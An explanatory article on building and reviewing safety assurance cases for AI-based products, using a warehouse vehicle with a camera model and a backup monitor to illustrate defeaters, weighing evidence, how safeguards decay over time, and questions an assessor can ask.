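An assessor cannot judge from test reports alone whether a product is safe enough. An assurance case connects the reports to a conclusion about safety. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it as a hierarchy of claims with evidence at the bottom and an argument leading from the evidence to the top claim. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs give a household example in an article for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety standards. A product is safe if, among other things, its electrical hazard is under control. That requires an undamaged power cable, which requires adequate insulation.

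For the warehouse vehicle, part of the case might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the camera model misses a person standing or crouching in the aisle, the vehicle stops before contact |
| Subclaims | The distance sensor detects the person at 2 m; the monitor signals within 0.5 seconds; the brakes take hold 0.33 seconds later and stop the vehicle within 0.75 m |
| Evidence | Staged encounters, times from fault injection, brake tests |
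| Assumptions | Dry floor, speed of at most 1.5 m/s, person not walking towards the vehicle |
| Doubt | Somebody may lean into the aisle above the sensor's beam |

Bloomfield and Rushby call such a doubt a defeater. The provider has to refute it, change the design or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Here the doubt is justified, so the maker might add a second sensor at chest height. The subclaims must also together be enough to prove the claim. If they are not, the argument has a gap, even if every test succeeded.

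Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from what somebody concludes from it. Suppose a test found that the monitor caught the dummy in 300 staged encounters. Anyone who concludes from this that the monitor will protect workers in this warehouse has to explain in the case why dummies in a closed aisle are a fair substitute for people at work.

A good argument also lets engineers conclude more from the same test hours. In their July 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers who already have strong reasons to believe a component is free of dangerous faults can expect about ten times as many failure-free hours as they have tested. Those reasons come from understanding how the component works, so engineers may not have them for AI components. The vehicle's maker could use this reasoning for a conventional scanner and brakes, but not for the camera model.

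### Confirmation bias, and the reply

The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a product is safe, and so tend to look for evidence that it is. A British inquiry found this problem in the safety case for the Nimrod, a type of military aircraft, after one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Those who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and missed the danger that led to the fire.

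Bloomfield and Rushby accept the criticism, naming complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards in assurance. Their reply is to build scepticism into the method. Authors must record defeaters and answer them, and somebody can write a counter-case, which argues that the product is unsafe. Reviewers also ask how much each piece of evidence adds, for example by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

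P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose the vehicle's monitor misses either 1 person in 100, as the maker claims, or 1 in 10. The chance of twenty trials without a miss is 82 percent in the first case and 12 percent in the second. The ratio of these chances is almost 7, so the trials clearly favour the maker's claim. A manual describing the monitor would exist in either case, so its ratio is about 1 and it doesn't help decide between them.

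The reply is convincing only if the people who raise the doubts are free to pursue them. An author under pressure to release a product can fill a list with doubts that are easy to refute. An assessor should therefore add doubts of their own and check whether any doubt has led the provider to change the design.

### How safeguards decay

A safeguard that passed every test can weaken afterwards, usually through a series of reasonable decisions:

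| What happens | How it shows | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff mute an alarm that is often wrong | Alarms drop suddenly, with no repair or update to explain it | Log every muting, and end it automatically |
| A technician turns off a monitor for maintenance and forgets it | The monitor has sent no signals, not even test signals, since the visit | Turn it back on after an hour |
| A manager loosens a threshold after false alarms | The value moves in small steps, always in the same direction | Require a new test for each change |
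| Tests check the alarm but never the fallback | Nobody can name the date of the last real stop | Trigger the whole chain at fixed intervals |
| A new model or camera makes the monitor's settings obsolete | The alarm rate changes on the day of the update | Repeat the fault injection after each update |
| Trained people leave | The emergency contact list contains former staff | Hold drills with whoever is on duty |

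Cloudflare's 2025 outages revealed safeguards that had looked sound because nobody had used them under such conditions. These included emergency access that depended on the failed network and an off switch that engineers had never tried on the type of rule involved in the December outage.

An assurance case lists its assumptions, so Adler and Kläs suggest that the product monitor some of them during operation to detect decay early. The vehicle could measure its braking distance at every stop and report when the floor is more slippery than the case assumes.

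### Questions for the assessor

| Question | A weak answer |
|---|---|
| Which worst-case outcomes have no test, and why? | "We tested the most common errors." |
| How do you know that the injected fault took effect? | "We changed the setting, and nothing bad happened." |
| What happens with the same fault when the safeguard is off? | "We have never tried that." |
| How long does it take to reach the safe state in the worst permitted conditions? | An average, or a time from a dry floor |
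| How close did the product come to doing harm? | "There were no collisions." |
| Who chose the test cases? | "The team that trained the model." |
| How often do both safeguards fail together, for each kind of fault? | "They use different technology." |
| Is the configuration you tested the one that runs here today? | "Very little has changed since then." |
| When did the fallback last run in the installed product? | "We have never needed it." |
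| Who took part in the last drill, and how long did they take? | "Everybody has read the plan." |
| Which result would make you withdraw the safety claim? | "We can't think of one." |
| Who can mute, disable or loosen the monitor, and what were the last ten changes? | "Only authorised staff can do that." |
| How many false alarms were there last month, and what did people do about them? | "The staff are used to them." |
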